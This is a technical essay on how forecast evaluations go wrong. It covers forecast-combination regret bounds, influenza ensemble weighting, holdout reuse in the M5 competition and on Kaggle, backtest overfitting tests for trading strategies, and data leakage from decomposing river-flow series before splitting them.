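An average regret bound of 0.15 per week is large when losses range from 0 to 1. If all ten methods have average losses within 0.15 of the best, equal weights meet the same bound with no training. The weekly bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so reaching 0.05 would take about 460 weeks, or nearly nine years. Actual regret is often much lower, because the bound covers the worst possible sequence of outcomes.

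The bound is also relative to the best single method over the whole year. In the wave example, the forecaster would have wanted A on the way up and something else on the way down, and the bound does not guarantee performance close to that of switching methods. The bound does not apply directly to the Hub's forecasts, because the WIS has no upper limit and would have to be rescaled or capped, and because the proof covers weighted means rather than weighted medians.

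Delay weakens the guarantee further. With four-week-ahead forecasts, a simple solution is to run four copies of the rule. The first handles origins 1, 5, 9 and so on, the second handles origins 2, 6, 10 and so on, and the other two follow the same pattern. The outcome of each copy's last forecast is then available before its next one. But each copy has only 13 rounds to learn from, so its bound is √(6.5 × 2.303) ≈ 3.9. The four bounds sum to 15.5, or 0.30 a week, which is twice the bound without delay. In general, an H-step horizon multiplies the bound by √H. *AAA* (2020), a paper on combining methods that track objects in video, gives a related result in which the regret grows with √((T + D) ln N), where D is the total delay.

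*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) used COVID-19 waves to compare equal weights and weights based on inverse WIS with adaptive weights from bandit algorithms, which are designed for choosing repeatedly between options of uncertain value. The adaptive weights mainly improved the balance between accuracy and the width of the prediction intervals, but didn't consistently reduce point forecast error.

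### Influenza from 2022 to 2026

CDC researchers have since applied the Hub's formula to influenza. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) recalculated three seasons of hospital admission forecasts with windows of two, four and six weeks and a weight limit of 0.3. They set the weights using the data as they stood at the time. The table shows the WIS relative to the equally weighted median, so values below 1 are improvements.

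| Ensemble and window | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
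| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Every column has at least one value below 1, but a forecaster has to pick the row in advance. Suppose CDC had always used the method that scored best the previous season. Nationally, the four-week median narrowly had the best score in 2022–23 but would have scored 1.11 in 2023–24. The six-week median was best in 2023–24 but would have scored 1.08 in 2024–25. For the states, the same policy would have scored 0.97 in 2023–24 and 1.04 in 2024–25. Three of these four choices would have been worse than equal weights.

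The two-week windows beat equal weights for the states in all three seasons, by between 2% and 13%. This could be a real advantage, because there are many more outcomes to learn from at state level, but it could also be chance, since it is the best pattern in a table of 36 numbers. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit changeable seasons like 2024–25, which had several peaks. They conclude that the equally weighted median may remain preferable until an alternative proves more consistent.

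They couldn't carry weights over from one season to the next because the set of models changed each year. The FluSight Network had avoided this problem by asking its teams to produce forecasts for seven past seasons with the same methods. Old scores can also mislead when a model is revised but keeps its name. *Influpaint*, the subject of *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), came 24th of 27 models by WIS in 2023–24. Its developers then improved it, and in 2024–25 it was among the best.

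Other real-time ensembles in 2024–25 did reasonably well. In England, the UK Health Security Agency's 14-day forecasts often performed about as well as optimal ensembles, according to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. Schienle reports that the German ensemble was among the best available forecasts but didn't consistently beat the individual models. Many of those models predicted that hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections would start falling in late January, but admissions peaked in mid-February.

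The US ensemble, still a median, has slipped in the rankings. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* ranks it second in the first season and fifth in the second, and CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) ranks it seventh of 39 models. It was one of only 12 models to beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, but its intervals missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. A Google model came first, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. One season's ranking can't establish whether that model's lead is stable enough to justify giving it extra weight next winter.

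## Reusing one holdout: the M5 leaderboard and trading backtests

After each influenza season, CDC's researchers could see which of their six weighting rules had scored best, but using that rule the next winter usually gave worse forecasts than equal weights. One reason is that epidemics change. Another, which applies to any comparison, is that the best of several scores tends to overstate how good the winning method is, and does so more as more methods are compared. A forecaster who keeps making choices based on the score on one held-out segment is reusing the holdout, and the score becomes too favourable even if every forecast used only data known at its origin.

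### How much the best score exaggerates

A method's error on a held-out segment is its long-run error plus a deviation that depends on which observations the segment happens to contain. Picking the lowest error favours methods with lucky deviations. Take k methods that are equally good, and let Xᵢ be the amount by which method i looks better than it is. If the Xᵢ are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then for any t > 0

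exp(t E[max Xᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(t max Xᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t Xᵢ)] = k exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive terms cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max Xᵢ] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2,

which is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ. The winner therefore looks better than it is by at most σ√(2 ln k) on average.

| Methods compared (k) | Expected exaggeration | Bound |
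|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6σ | 1.2σ |
| 10 | 1.5σ | 2.1σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.0σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 3.7σ |

If a forecaster tries 100 settings of a combination model, all with a true MASE of 0.80, and noise in the held-out scores has a standard deviation of 0.02, the best setting will score about 0.75 on the held-out months. On new months it will score about 0.80. A simulation in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) showed the same effect on pure noise. The best score among K independent strategies grew in proportion to √(ln K), while the winner's score on separate later data stayed at the level of chance. With 1,000 strategies, the winner's score on the data used to select it was typically about five times its score on the later data.

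The exaggeration is smaller when the candidates' deviations are correlated. If every pair of deviations has correlation ρ, each deviation consists of a part common to all candidates and a part of its own with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). The common part cannot affect which candidate wins, so only the candidate's own part enters the formula. With ρ = 0.9, the expected exaggeration for 100 candidates falls from 2.5σ to 0.8σ. Combinations of the same base methods are often at least this correlated. The common part still affects the reported score, because an unusually easy segment improves every candidate's score.

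The formula assumes that the forecaster fixed the candidates in advance. Someone who sees each score before building the next candidate can exaggerate their accuracy more. In a contest with yes-or-no answers, for example, an entrant could submit sets of random guesses, keep those that score above 50% and combine them by majority vote. The exaggeration then grows roughly with √k, although the entrant has learned nothing that would help predict new data.

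### The public and private windows of M5

The M4 organisers held their next competition, M5, in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. As Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) describe in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, entrants forecast the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, 28 days ahead. The data fell into three consecutive parts:

| Days | Use |
|---|---|
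| 1–1,913 | available to entrants from the start |
| 1,914–1,941 | public window: up to five scored submissions a day until 31 May, after which entrants received the sales figures |
| 1,942–1,969 | private window: decided the result, with no scores before the end |

The score, the WRMSSE, resembles the MASE but uses squared errors and weights each series by its recent dollar sales. It also gives equal weight to twelve levels of aggregation, so the single series of total sales counts as much as all 30,490 series for each product in each store combined.

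The 5,507 teams made 88,136 submissions, about 78% of them while the public leaderboard was live. Each team then had to choose one submission for the final ranking. Only 415 teams (7.5%) beat the best benchmark, a simple exponential smoothing method. If every team had chosen the submission that turned out best, 672 (12.2%) would have beaten it. Makridakis and colleagues think misleading validation scores probably explain the difference. But 12.2% overstates what better validation could have achieved, because each team's best submission can only be identified from the scores on the private window.

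The prize-winning entries mostly relied on averaging and on several validation windows:

| Place | Forecast for each series | Data used for validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal-weight average of six boosted-tree models | last four 28-day windows |
| 2 | equal-weight average of five boosted-tree models, adjusted towards neural network forecasts of total sales | last four 28-day windows |
| 3 | equal-weight average of 43 neural networks | last fourteen 28-day windows |
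| 4 | boosted trees, with a separate model for each store and week of the horizon | last five 28-day windows |
| 5 | boosted trees for each department, rescaled to match recent sales | 500 days drawn at random |

All five used the validation windows to choose and tune their models, and none estimated combination weights. The winner looked at both the mean and the standard deviation of the errors across windows. Models that fed each day's forecast back in as an input for the next day were more accurate on average but less stable than models that forecast all 28 days directly, so the winner averaged the two kinds.

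### How the rankings changed

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, reran the winner's code on five consecutive 28-day windows to see how much the result depended on the period. The last two windows were the public and private ones. The table gives the WRMSSE of the six models and of their average, with scores for the three earliest windows averaged. "Recursive" models reuse their own forecasts as inputs.

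| Model | Three earlier windows | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, by store | 0.650 | 0.474 | 0.667 |
| Recursive, by store and category | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.579 |
| Recursive, by store and department | 0.589 | 0.569 | 0.548 |
| Direct, by store | 0.673 | 0.773 | 0.525 |
| Direct, by store and category | 0.723 | 0.757 | 0.547 |
| Direct, by store and department | 0.742 | 0.852 | 0.599 |
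| Equal-weight combination | 0.589 | 0.634 | 0.518 |

The model that scored best on the public window scored worst on the private one, so a team that chose by the leaderboard would have scored 0.667. A team that chose by the average of all four earlier windows would have picked the recursive model by store and department, which scored 0.548 on the private window and would have placed around 11th. It would not have picked the winning combination, whose average over the four windows was slightly worse (0.600 against 0.584).

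The fourth-placed team was surprised by its success because its method, which scored 0.535 on the private window, had scored 0.613 on the public window and 0.630 and 0.656 on two of the earlier ones. Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend several rolling test windows for future competitions. They also tested their own alternative, which forecasts sales by store and department and divides the forecasts among the products. It averaged 0.563 over the five windows, compared with 0.584 for the winning combination, but its private score of 0.567 would have placed it only about 35th.

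These reversals don't require anyone to have tuned against the leaderboard. The two windows were different periods, and errors at the aggregate levels depend heavily on what is specific to a period. If N product forecasts have errors with variance 1 and pairwise correlation ρ, the error of their sum has variance

N(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For 30,490 series, a correlation of 0.01 between their errors makes this variance 306 times as large as with independent errors. Ma and Fildes found that these correlations changed from window to window. The training did not account for them because it minimised the errors of individual products.

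Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, ranked the top 50 entries separately on the first and last 14 days of the private window. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.14, or 0.74 when they scored only the forecasts for individual products in individual stores. The two halves also differ in forecast horizon, which may explain some of the disagreement. But when they split the series at random instead, so both halves covered the same days, the correlation between the rankings of the top five was still only 0.29. They expect broad conclusions, such as the effectiveness of decision trees, to hold even though the exact rankings would not.

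Tuning against the leaderboard probably added to the instability. Many entrants multiplied all their forecasts by a constant. A constant above 1 improved scores on the public window, while one below 1 worked better on the private window. Kolassa (2021) adds in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that contests reward erratic forecasts. An entrant who cares only about reaching the top ten loses nothing by falling from 20th to 50th, so a risky forecast is worth submitting. This incentive favours luck even in the private window, where nobody can see the scores.

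### Why many Kaggle contests showed little overfitting

M5 seems to contradict the largest study of holdout reuse, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019). The study compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had overfitted the public data, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores stalled, but in most contests the two rose together. Among the top 10% of submissions to the four largest contests scored by accuracy, any gap was only about one percentage point, despite up to 35,000 submissions.

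The selection formula makes this less surprising. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy of 80%, σ is 0.4 percentage points. The best of 100 equally good independent models would score 1.0 points above its true accuracy. If the models had a correlation of 0.9, the excess would be 0.3 points. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many submissions were correlated because entrants used the same software libraries. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

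*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception from a 2014 contest to detect the Higgs boson, in which a team that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, finds that public and private scores generally move together but with considerable variance.

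In an ordinary contest, Kaggle splits the public and private examples at random, so both come from the same distribution. In M5 the private window came after the public one, so the distribution could change between them. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately excluded such shifts from their definition of overfitting, and the contest with the largest gap between public and private accuracy lacked a properly random split.

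The M5 public window also has fewer independent observations than its 850,000-plus daily sales figures suggest, because they all come from the same four weeks, with one Mother's Day and one spell of weather in each place. One of the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues identified had a similar weakness, as its 4,000 test examples came from only seven people. They did not study regression, the type of task that includes sales forecasting. They also compared scores rather than ranks, because tiny random differences in score can reorder a crowded leaderboard. The changes in M5 were larger than that. Of the winner's six models, the one with the best public score went from 0.474 to 0.667.

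### Leaderboards that reveal less

Organisers can limit holdout reuse by giving entrants less information. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a leaderboard that changes a team's displayed score only when a new submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that margin. If the margin is 0.01 and a team's best error rate is 0.52, a submission with 0.515 leaves the display at 0.52, and one with 0.507 changes it to 0.51. An entrant who submits random guesses learns almost nothing, because the displayed score nearly always stays the same. The accuracy guarantee covers only the best submission so far, which is the only one a leaderboard needs to rank.

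The Ladder assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from one distribution and that there are enough of them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed to keep the error within ε grows in proportion to M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts an entrant controls. Halving the error takes about eight times as many examples. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting on small samples.

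*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a reusable holdout for analysts who want to check many ideas. The analyst can explore the training data freely but can query the holdout only through an algorithm. For each query, such as a model's error rate, the algorithm compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout. If they roughly agree, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. Only these noisy answers reveal much about the holdout, and the algorithm limits how many it gives. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted ideas the algorithm can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

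The reusable holdout also assumes that all the data come from one distribution. Neither remedy would have solved the main problem in M5, because even a perfectly accurate score for days 1,914–1,941 is a poor guide to the score for days 1,942–1,969. Both remedies also require someone to control access to the outcomes, which nobody can do on a public benchmark such as GIFT-Eval.

### Testing the best of many trading strategies

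Traders face the same problem in backtests, usually without an organiser to hide the outcomes. They can try thousands of strategies on the same price history. A common measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. For a strategy without skill, the yearly Sharpe ratio measured over Y years has a standard deviation of about 1/√Y. The best of 100 independent strategies without skill is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. After five years, that is a ratio of about 2.5/√5 = 1.1, which would look impressive on its own. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes how Bailey and colleagues turned this into a minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best ratio of 100 such strategies below 1, the backtest must cover at least 2.5² ≈ 6.3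 years.

In 2000, the economist Halbert White proposed the Reality Check, a formal test of whether the best strategy's advantage over a benchmark is larger than luck would produce in a search across strategies. Let d̄ᵢ be strategy i's average advantage over n days.

1. Record the largest advantage, V = √n max d̄ᵢ.
2. Build an artificial history of n days by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random, with replacement. Use the same days for every strategy, which preserves the correlations between them.
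3. Compute each strategy's average advantage d̄ᵢ* in the artificial history and record V* = √n max(d̄ᵢ* − d̄ᵢ). Subtracting d̄ᵢ imitates a world in which no strategy has a true advantage.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of V* values that are at least as large as V.

If 300 of 1,000 artificial histories give a V* above V, luck alone could explain the result. The test must include every strategy the trader tried, because leaving out the failures makes the search look smaller than it was.

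Including very poor strategies can make the test less able to detect a good one. Step 3 treats a strategy that loses heavily as if its true advantage were zero, so its random fluctuations raise V* even though it had no chance of being the best. Hansen's later test for superior predictive ability (SPA) reduces the influence of such strategies. *4Cast Lab* (2026) compared the approaches on simulated data. When the series was a random walk, which no model can beat, reporting the best model on the test set still produced a false success in 32% of data sets. Requiring a significant difference after a correction for multiple comparisons cut this to 1% or less, but also reduced the detection of a strong signal from 87% to 31%. The Reality Check never rejected the null hypothesis. Among the methods that controlled false successes, the SPA test detected real ones most often.

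### Searching over window lengths and split dates

A researcher can also try several dates for the split and choose the one that gives the best result. Suppose a model's yearly advantage over a benchmark in years 6 to 10 is −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. Its average advantage is 0 in a test that starts in year 6, 0.75 in one that starts in year 7, and 1.67 in one that starts in year 8. If the researcher reports only the test that starts in year 8, readers can't tell that it was the best of three.

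*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Inoue and Rossi, 2011) examines the length of the window used to estimate a model. Published studies of exchange rates used windows of 42 to 216 observations, generally with little explanation. If a researcher tries several lengths and reports the best, the usual test finds predictive ability too often. A researcher who uses a single arbitrary length may instead miss predictive ability that is present in only part of the sample.

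Inoue and Rossi compute the test statistic for every window length between 15% and 85% of the sample and use either the largest value or the average. The critical values account for the search, so the largest statistic must exceed a higher threshold than a statistic from a single window would. On exchange rates, these tests gave stronger evidence of predictive ability than earlier studies had. In several cases that evidence came from short windows, which suit unstable relationships. Inoue and Rossi also describe independent work by Hansen and Timmermann from the same year on the date that separates estimation from testing. Hansen and Timmermann likewise take the most favourable result over all the dates considered and correct for the search. Their test covers models estimated on an expanding window, where one model contains all the terms of the other.

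A forecaster who learns combination weights makes these choices too. In the 120-month example, the fitting segment could have ended at a month other than 60, but choosing that month by comparing errors on months 97–120 would reuse the holdout.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu took a different approach. Instead of testing whether the best strategy has an advantage, they estimate how often choosing the best strategy on one half of the data leads to a below-median result on the other half. A small table of returns, in percent, illustrates the procedure:

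| Strategy | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | −6 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −2 | −3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Four periods can be divided into two halves in three ways. Each half is used once for choosing and once for checking, which makes six rounds. The winner here is the strategy with the highest total return, which keeps the arithmetic simple, although traders would normally use the Sharpe ratio.

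| Periods for choosing | Winner | Periods for checking | Winner's rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | 3, 4 | 4th |
| 3, 4 | C | 1, 2 | 4th |
| 1, 3 | B | 2, 4 | 1st |
| 2, 4 | B | 1, 3 | 1st |
| 1, 4 | A | 2, 3 | 4th |
| 2, 3 | B | 1, 4 | 2nd |

The winner fell below the median in three of six rounds, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 0.5. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to trading strategies proposed by language models, calculates this probability as the share of rounds with λ ≤ 0, where λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)) and ω is the winner's relative rank in the checking half. Here ω is the winner's rank from the bottom divided by 5, so the three rounds in which the winner came last have ω = 0.2 and λ = −1.4. That study uses 16 blocks, which give 12,870 rounds, and includes every strategy the language model tried.

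The probability describes the selection process, not the strategy selected. Strategy B has the highest total over all four periods and never finished below second place in a checking half, yet the probability is still 0.5 because half the rounds chose A or C. *Learning the dynamics of technical trading strategies* (2019) points out that "in-sample" here refers to the data used to choose between finished backtests, not the data used to fit each strategy. The procedure won't detect look-ahead in the fitting itself.

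*Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) argues that equal halves help because performance measures are easier to compare over equal lengths of time, and swapping the halves ensures that neither is systematically easier. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticizes the method because the checking halves overlap heavily and are therefore highly correlated. All 12,870 rounds reuse the same 16 blocks of data. The rounds also ignore time order, so a strategy that earned money for years and then stopped would count the same as one that had only recently begun to work.

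### Purging and embargo

The outcomes that trading models are trained to predict often overlap in time. A common target is the return over the next five days. The target for day 40 covers days 41–45 and the target for day 41 covers days 42–46, so they share four days. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model has been trained on most of the outcome it is tested on.

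Purging removes the training rows whose targets overlap with those of the test rows. With test rows 41–60, the test targets cover days 42–65, so purging deletes rows 37–40 and 61–64. An embargo deletes more rows after the test block, perhaps 65–74, because inputs such as a ten-day average still contain returns from the test period. The gaps of p + H − 1 rows around blocked cross-validation's test blocks served the same purpose. Rolling-origin evaluation, which traders call walk-forward testing, needs no embargo because it never trains on rows after the test block. It still needs the purge before each test block, because the target for day 40 isn't known until day 45 and so wasn't available for training a model on day 41.

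Gaps take up more data when inputs and targets are long. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) uses inputs that reach back 60 trading days and forecasts up to 20 days ahead. It leaves out 140 dates between the training and validation data and another 140 between the validation and test data, while each of its validation and test blocks is only 126 dates long.

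Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves a general limit on what any scheme can achieve. Let α be the smallest training set as a share of the sample, β the share of the sample that serves for testing, and Λ the largest share that lies in the training data after a test point. Then

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ.

A scheme that respects time order has Λ = 0. If there are 100 observations and each model must be fitted on at least 60, such a scheme can test on at most 40. Five-fold cross-validation fits each model on 80 observations and tests on all 100 across the five folds, but its Λ is 0.8.

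The harm depends on how close the later training data are to the test points, not on how many there are. If losses lie between −M and M, the resulting bias at a test point is at most 2M times a coefficient measuring how strongly the series up to that point and the later training data depend on each other. The coefficient shrinks with distance if the series has a short memory. In Li's simulation on pure noise, where the true correlation between predictions and outcomes was zero, shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave an average correlation of 0.32. Cross-validation with contiguous blocks used just as much future data but gave 0.004.

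### Walk-forward against combinatorial cross-validation

Walk-forward testing produces a single history of results, which may be a lucky one. Combinatorial purged cross-validation produces several by changing which periods are held out. For example, a trader can split the data into six consecutive groups and hold out two at a time, which gives 15 possible test pairs. For each pair, the trader trains on the other four groups, after purging and an embargo. Each group is tested five times, so the trader can join the forecasts into five complete histories.

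Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco compared the combinatorial method with walk-forward testing in 2024, using synthetic data, where the true process is known. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) reports that they found the combinatorial method better at limiting overfitting, but that walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic trading simulations. Synthetic data makes the comparison clean, but the result depends on how the artificial markets behave. In Schnaubelt's simulations, also with a known process, whether cross-validation or time-ordered schemes did better depended on what drifted and how fast.

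Li's analysis leads to a similar reservation. Purging and an embargo work well when a series' dependence on its past fades quickly, but no gap can correct for a permanent change in the process. A model trained on 2020–2024 and tested on 2019 has learned from market conditions that a trader in 2019 had not yet seen. The five histories are also less informative than five independent ones, because they all contain the same six groups of data. A market crash in one group appears in all five histories.

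The choice of method does not remove the selection bias either. A trader who compares 1,000 strategies by their average result over the five histories will still pick one that was partly lucky. Averaging makes σ smaller but leaves the factor √(2 ln k) unchanged. Only data from after the strategy was chosen can provide an unbiased score for it.

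## River-flow models: leakage from decomposing a series before splitting it

Purging and an embargo delete rows that overlap with the test period. They don't help when preprocessing has already put later values into every row, as happened in many studies of river flow. These studies used hybrid models, which split a series into components that add up to the original, such as a slow trend, a yearly cycle and rapid fluctuations. The forecaster either predicts each component separately and adds the forecasts, or feeds all the components into one model that predicts the flow directly.

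Three kinds of decomposition are common. Wavelet methods apply filters of increasing width to separate fast changes from slow ones. Empirical mode decomposition (EMD) draws one curve through the peaks of the series and another through the troughs, subtracts their average, and repeats this until only a trend remains. Variational mode decomposition (VMD) looks for a preset number of components, each concentrated around a single frequency. In their usual form, all three calculate a component's value in a given month partly from later months. If the forecaster decomposes the whole series before splitting it, the inputs contain information about the values being forecast.

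### How a moving average reveals the next month

A centred three-month average is about the simplest decomposition there is. It splits the series y into a smooth part s and a remainder r:

s(t) = [y(t−1) + y(t) + y(t+1)] / 3 and r(t) = y(t) − s(t).

In the earlier cross-validation example, a regression could recover its target exactly from such an average and the last two observations. Here, the next month's value is y(t+1) = 3s(t) − y(t) − y(t−1).

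Let y be white noise, here independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Any forecast f calculated from data up to month t is independent of y(t+1), so its mean squared error is

E[(y(t+1) − f)²] = 1 + E[f²] ≥ 1.

Without leakage, no forecast can have an error below 1, and always forecasting zero gives an error of exactly 1. The model with s(t) among its inputs has an error of 0.

Forecasting the components separately doesn't remove the leak. The best linear forecast of s(t+1) from s(t) is ⅔s(t), and that of r(t+1) from r(t) is −⅔r(t). Their sum has an error of [5y(t+1) + 2y(t) − 4y(t−1)]/9. The mean square of this error is 45/81, or 0.56, so the hybrid appears to explain 44% of the variance of pure noise.

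In live use, y(t+1) doesn't exist yet, so the forecaster has to calculate s(t) another way. If they average the two months they have, the formula 3s(t) − y(t) − y(t−1) gives [y(t) + y(t−1)]/2, which has a mean squared error of 1.5. The table shows how the same regression would perform under three procedures.

| Decomposition | Error in fitting | Error in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole series, once | 0 | 0 |
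| Fitting segment once, then again at each test origin | 0 | 1.5 |
| Again at every origin in both segments | 1 | 1 |

The second procedure keeps test data out of the fitting segment, but it still fails because the inputs in each fitting row contain that row's target. The result looks like ordinary overfitting. Under the third procedure, the two-month average has no predictive value, so the regression forecasts zero.

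The same leak would give a combination the wrong weights. If the forecaster decomposed the whole series and then combined the hybrid with a forecast of zero, the hybrid would have zero error in the weighting segment and would get all the weight. Its correct weight is 0, because its live forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes.

*Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves the same point for the empirical wavelet transform, which builds its filters from the series' own frequency spectrum. Each component is a weighted sum Σ g(τ) y(t−τ) over positive and negative τ. The filter's frequency response is a squared magnitude and therefore real, so the weights are symmetric, and the value three months ahead gets the same weight as the value three months back.

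### What happened when researchers closed the leak

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2015) tested six hybrids on monthly river flow, combining wavelets, EMD and singular spectrum analysis (another decomposition method) with classical time-series models and neural networks. In a "hindcast" experiment, where the decomposition included the validation period, all six beat the same models without decomposition. In a true forecast, all six did worse than the plain models. The same reversal occurred in the white-noise example, where an apparently perfect model ended up worse than forecasting zero.

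Du, Zhao and Lei (2017), in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform*, likewise found that components from these two methods contained future values. The hybrid models that used these components had falsely low errors in development and large errors in testing.

Fang, Huang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2019. They repeated the decomposition as each new month arrived, so the inputs contained no future flow, and wavelets and VMD still improved the forecasts. EMD was unsuitable because the number of components changed as the series grew, and a fitted model needs a fixed number of inputs. However, they took the targets for their component models from a decomposition of the whole series, so some leakage may have remained.

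Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2020) reported much larger gains in *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting*. They used 792 months of flow data from each of three stations on the Wei River in China and tested on the last ten years. They measured accuracy by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the mean flow. VMD with support vector regression, a machine-learning method, averaged above 0.8 at every horizon. One month ahead, its efficiency was 139% higher than that of ARIMA without decomposition. Seven months ahead, it was still 132% higher than ARIMA's efficiency at one month.

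River flow should be harder to predict seven months ahead than one month ahead, so leakage is a likely reason the forecasts were almost as accurate at seven months. Zuo and colleagues added each test month to the known data, decomposed the extended series, and took from it the row whose target was the month just added. The inputs therefore came from a decomposition that included the outcome. When they instead took each month's components from a decomposition that ended with that month, the test efficiency was considerably lower for three of the four decomposition methods. They attribute the difference to distortion at the end of the data, but leakage in the first procedure would produce the same difference. In the same study, a wavelet method that uses no later values had an efficiency 51% below ARIMA's when forecasting one month ahead.

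### Decomposing again at every origin

For one-month-ahead forecasts of the 120-month series from the first section, a correct procedure would be:

1. Choose the decomposition method, the number of components and the number of recent values to use from each, looking only at months 1–60.
2. For each origin t from 24 to 59, decompose months 1 to t. The last few values of each component are the inputs, and the original observation y(t+1) is the target.
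3. Fit the model to these 36 rows.
4. At each origin from 60 to 95, decompose months 1 to t again and forecast month t+1. Use the errors to fit the combination weights.
5. Refit the model on the rows from origins 24–95, then forecast from origins 96–119 in the same way to test it.

This takes 96 decompositions instead of one. Using the original observation as the target avoids a second leak, because a component's value in month t+1 also depends on later months. Any scaling must also use statistics from the fitting data.

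A forecaster can check for leakage by building all the input rows, deleting the last month of data and building the rows again. If any row from an earlier origin changes, the inputs contain later values.

In a similar comparison of the decomposition itself, Zuo and colleagues applied VMD to 791 months of flow and then to all 792. The components were nearly the same in the middle of the series but completely different at the end. Without later months, VMD has to extrapolate, and this most distorts the recent values that matter most to a forecast.

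One remedy is to pad the series with a simple forecast before decomposing it. Zhang and colleagues found that well-designed padding could improve accuracy. But in the moving-average example, replacing y(t+1) with a padding value p gives s(t) = [y(t−1) + y(t) + p]/3, and the formula for the next month returns exactly p. The hybrid forecast is then no better than the simple forecast used for padding.

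Another remedy accepts the distortion but makes it the same in fitting and in use, as the five steps above do. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), which forecasts electricity load, describes two versions. A moving window decomposes only the values the model will use as inputs. Walk-forward decomposition decomposes a longer history and passes only the most recent decomposed values to the model.

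A third option is a wavelet filter that looks only backwards. The simplest splits y(t) into [y(t) + y(t−1)]/2 and [y(t) − y(t−1)]/2, which add up to y(t) and never change when new data arrive. Quilty (2018), in *An ensemble wavelet-based stochastic data-driven framework*, a thesis that includes a study written with Adamowski, recommends filters of this kind and removes the values at the start of the series that lack enough history. With a filter of length J and L levels of decomposition, that means removing

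(2ᴸ − 1)(J − 1) + 1

values. At four levels, a filter of length 2 costs 16 months and one of length 20 costs 286. The longer filter is affordable with 792 months but impossible with 120.

### Whether honest decomposition helps

A decomposition without leakage uses only past values, so it adds no information. It can help only by making the pattern in those values easier for a model to learn. The gains should therefore be modest and depend on the model.

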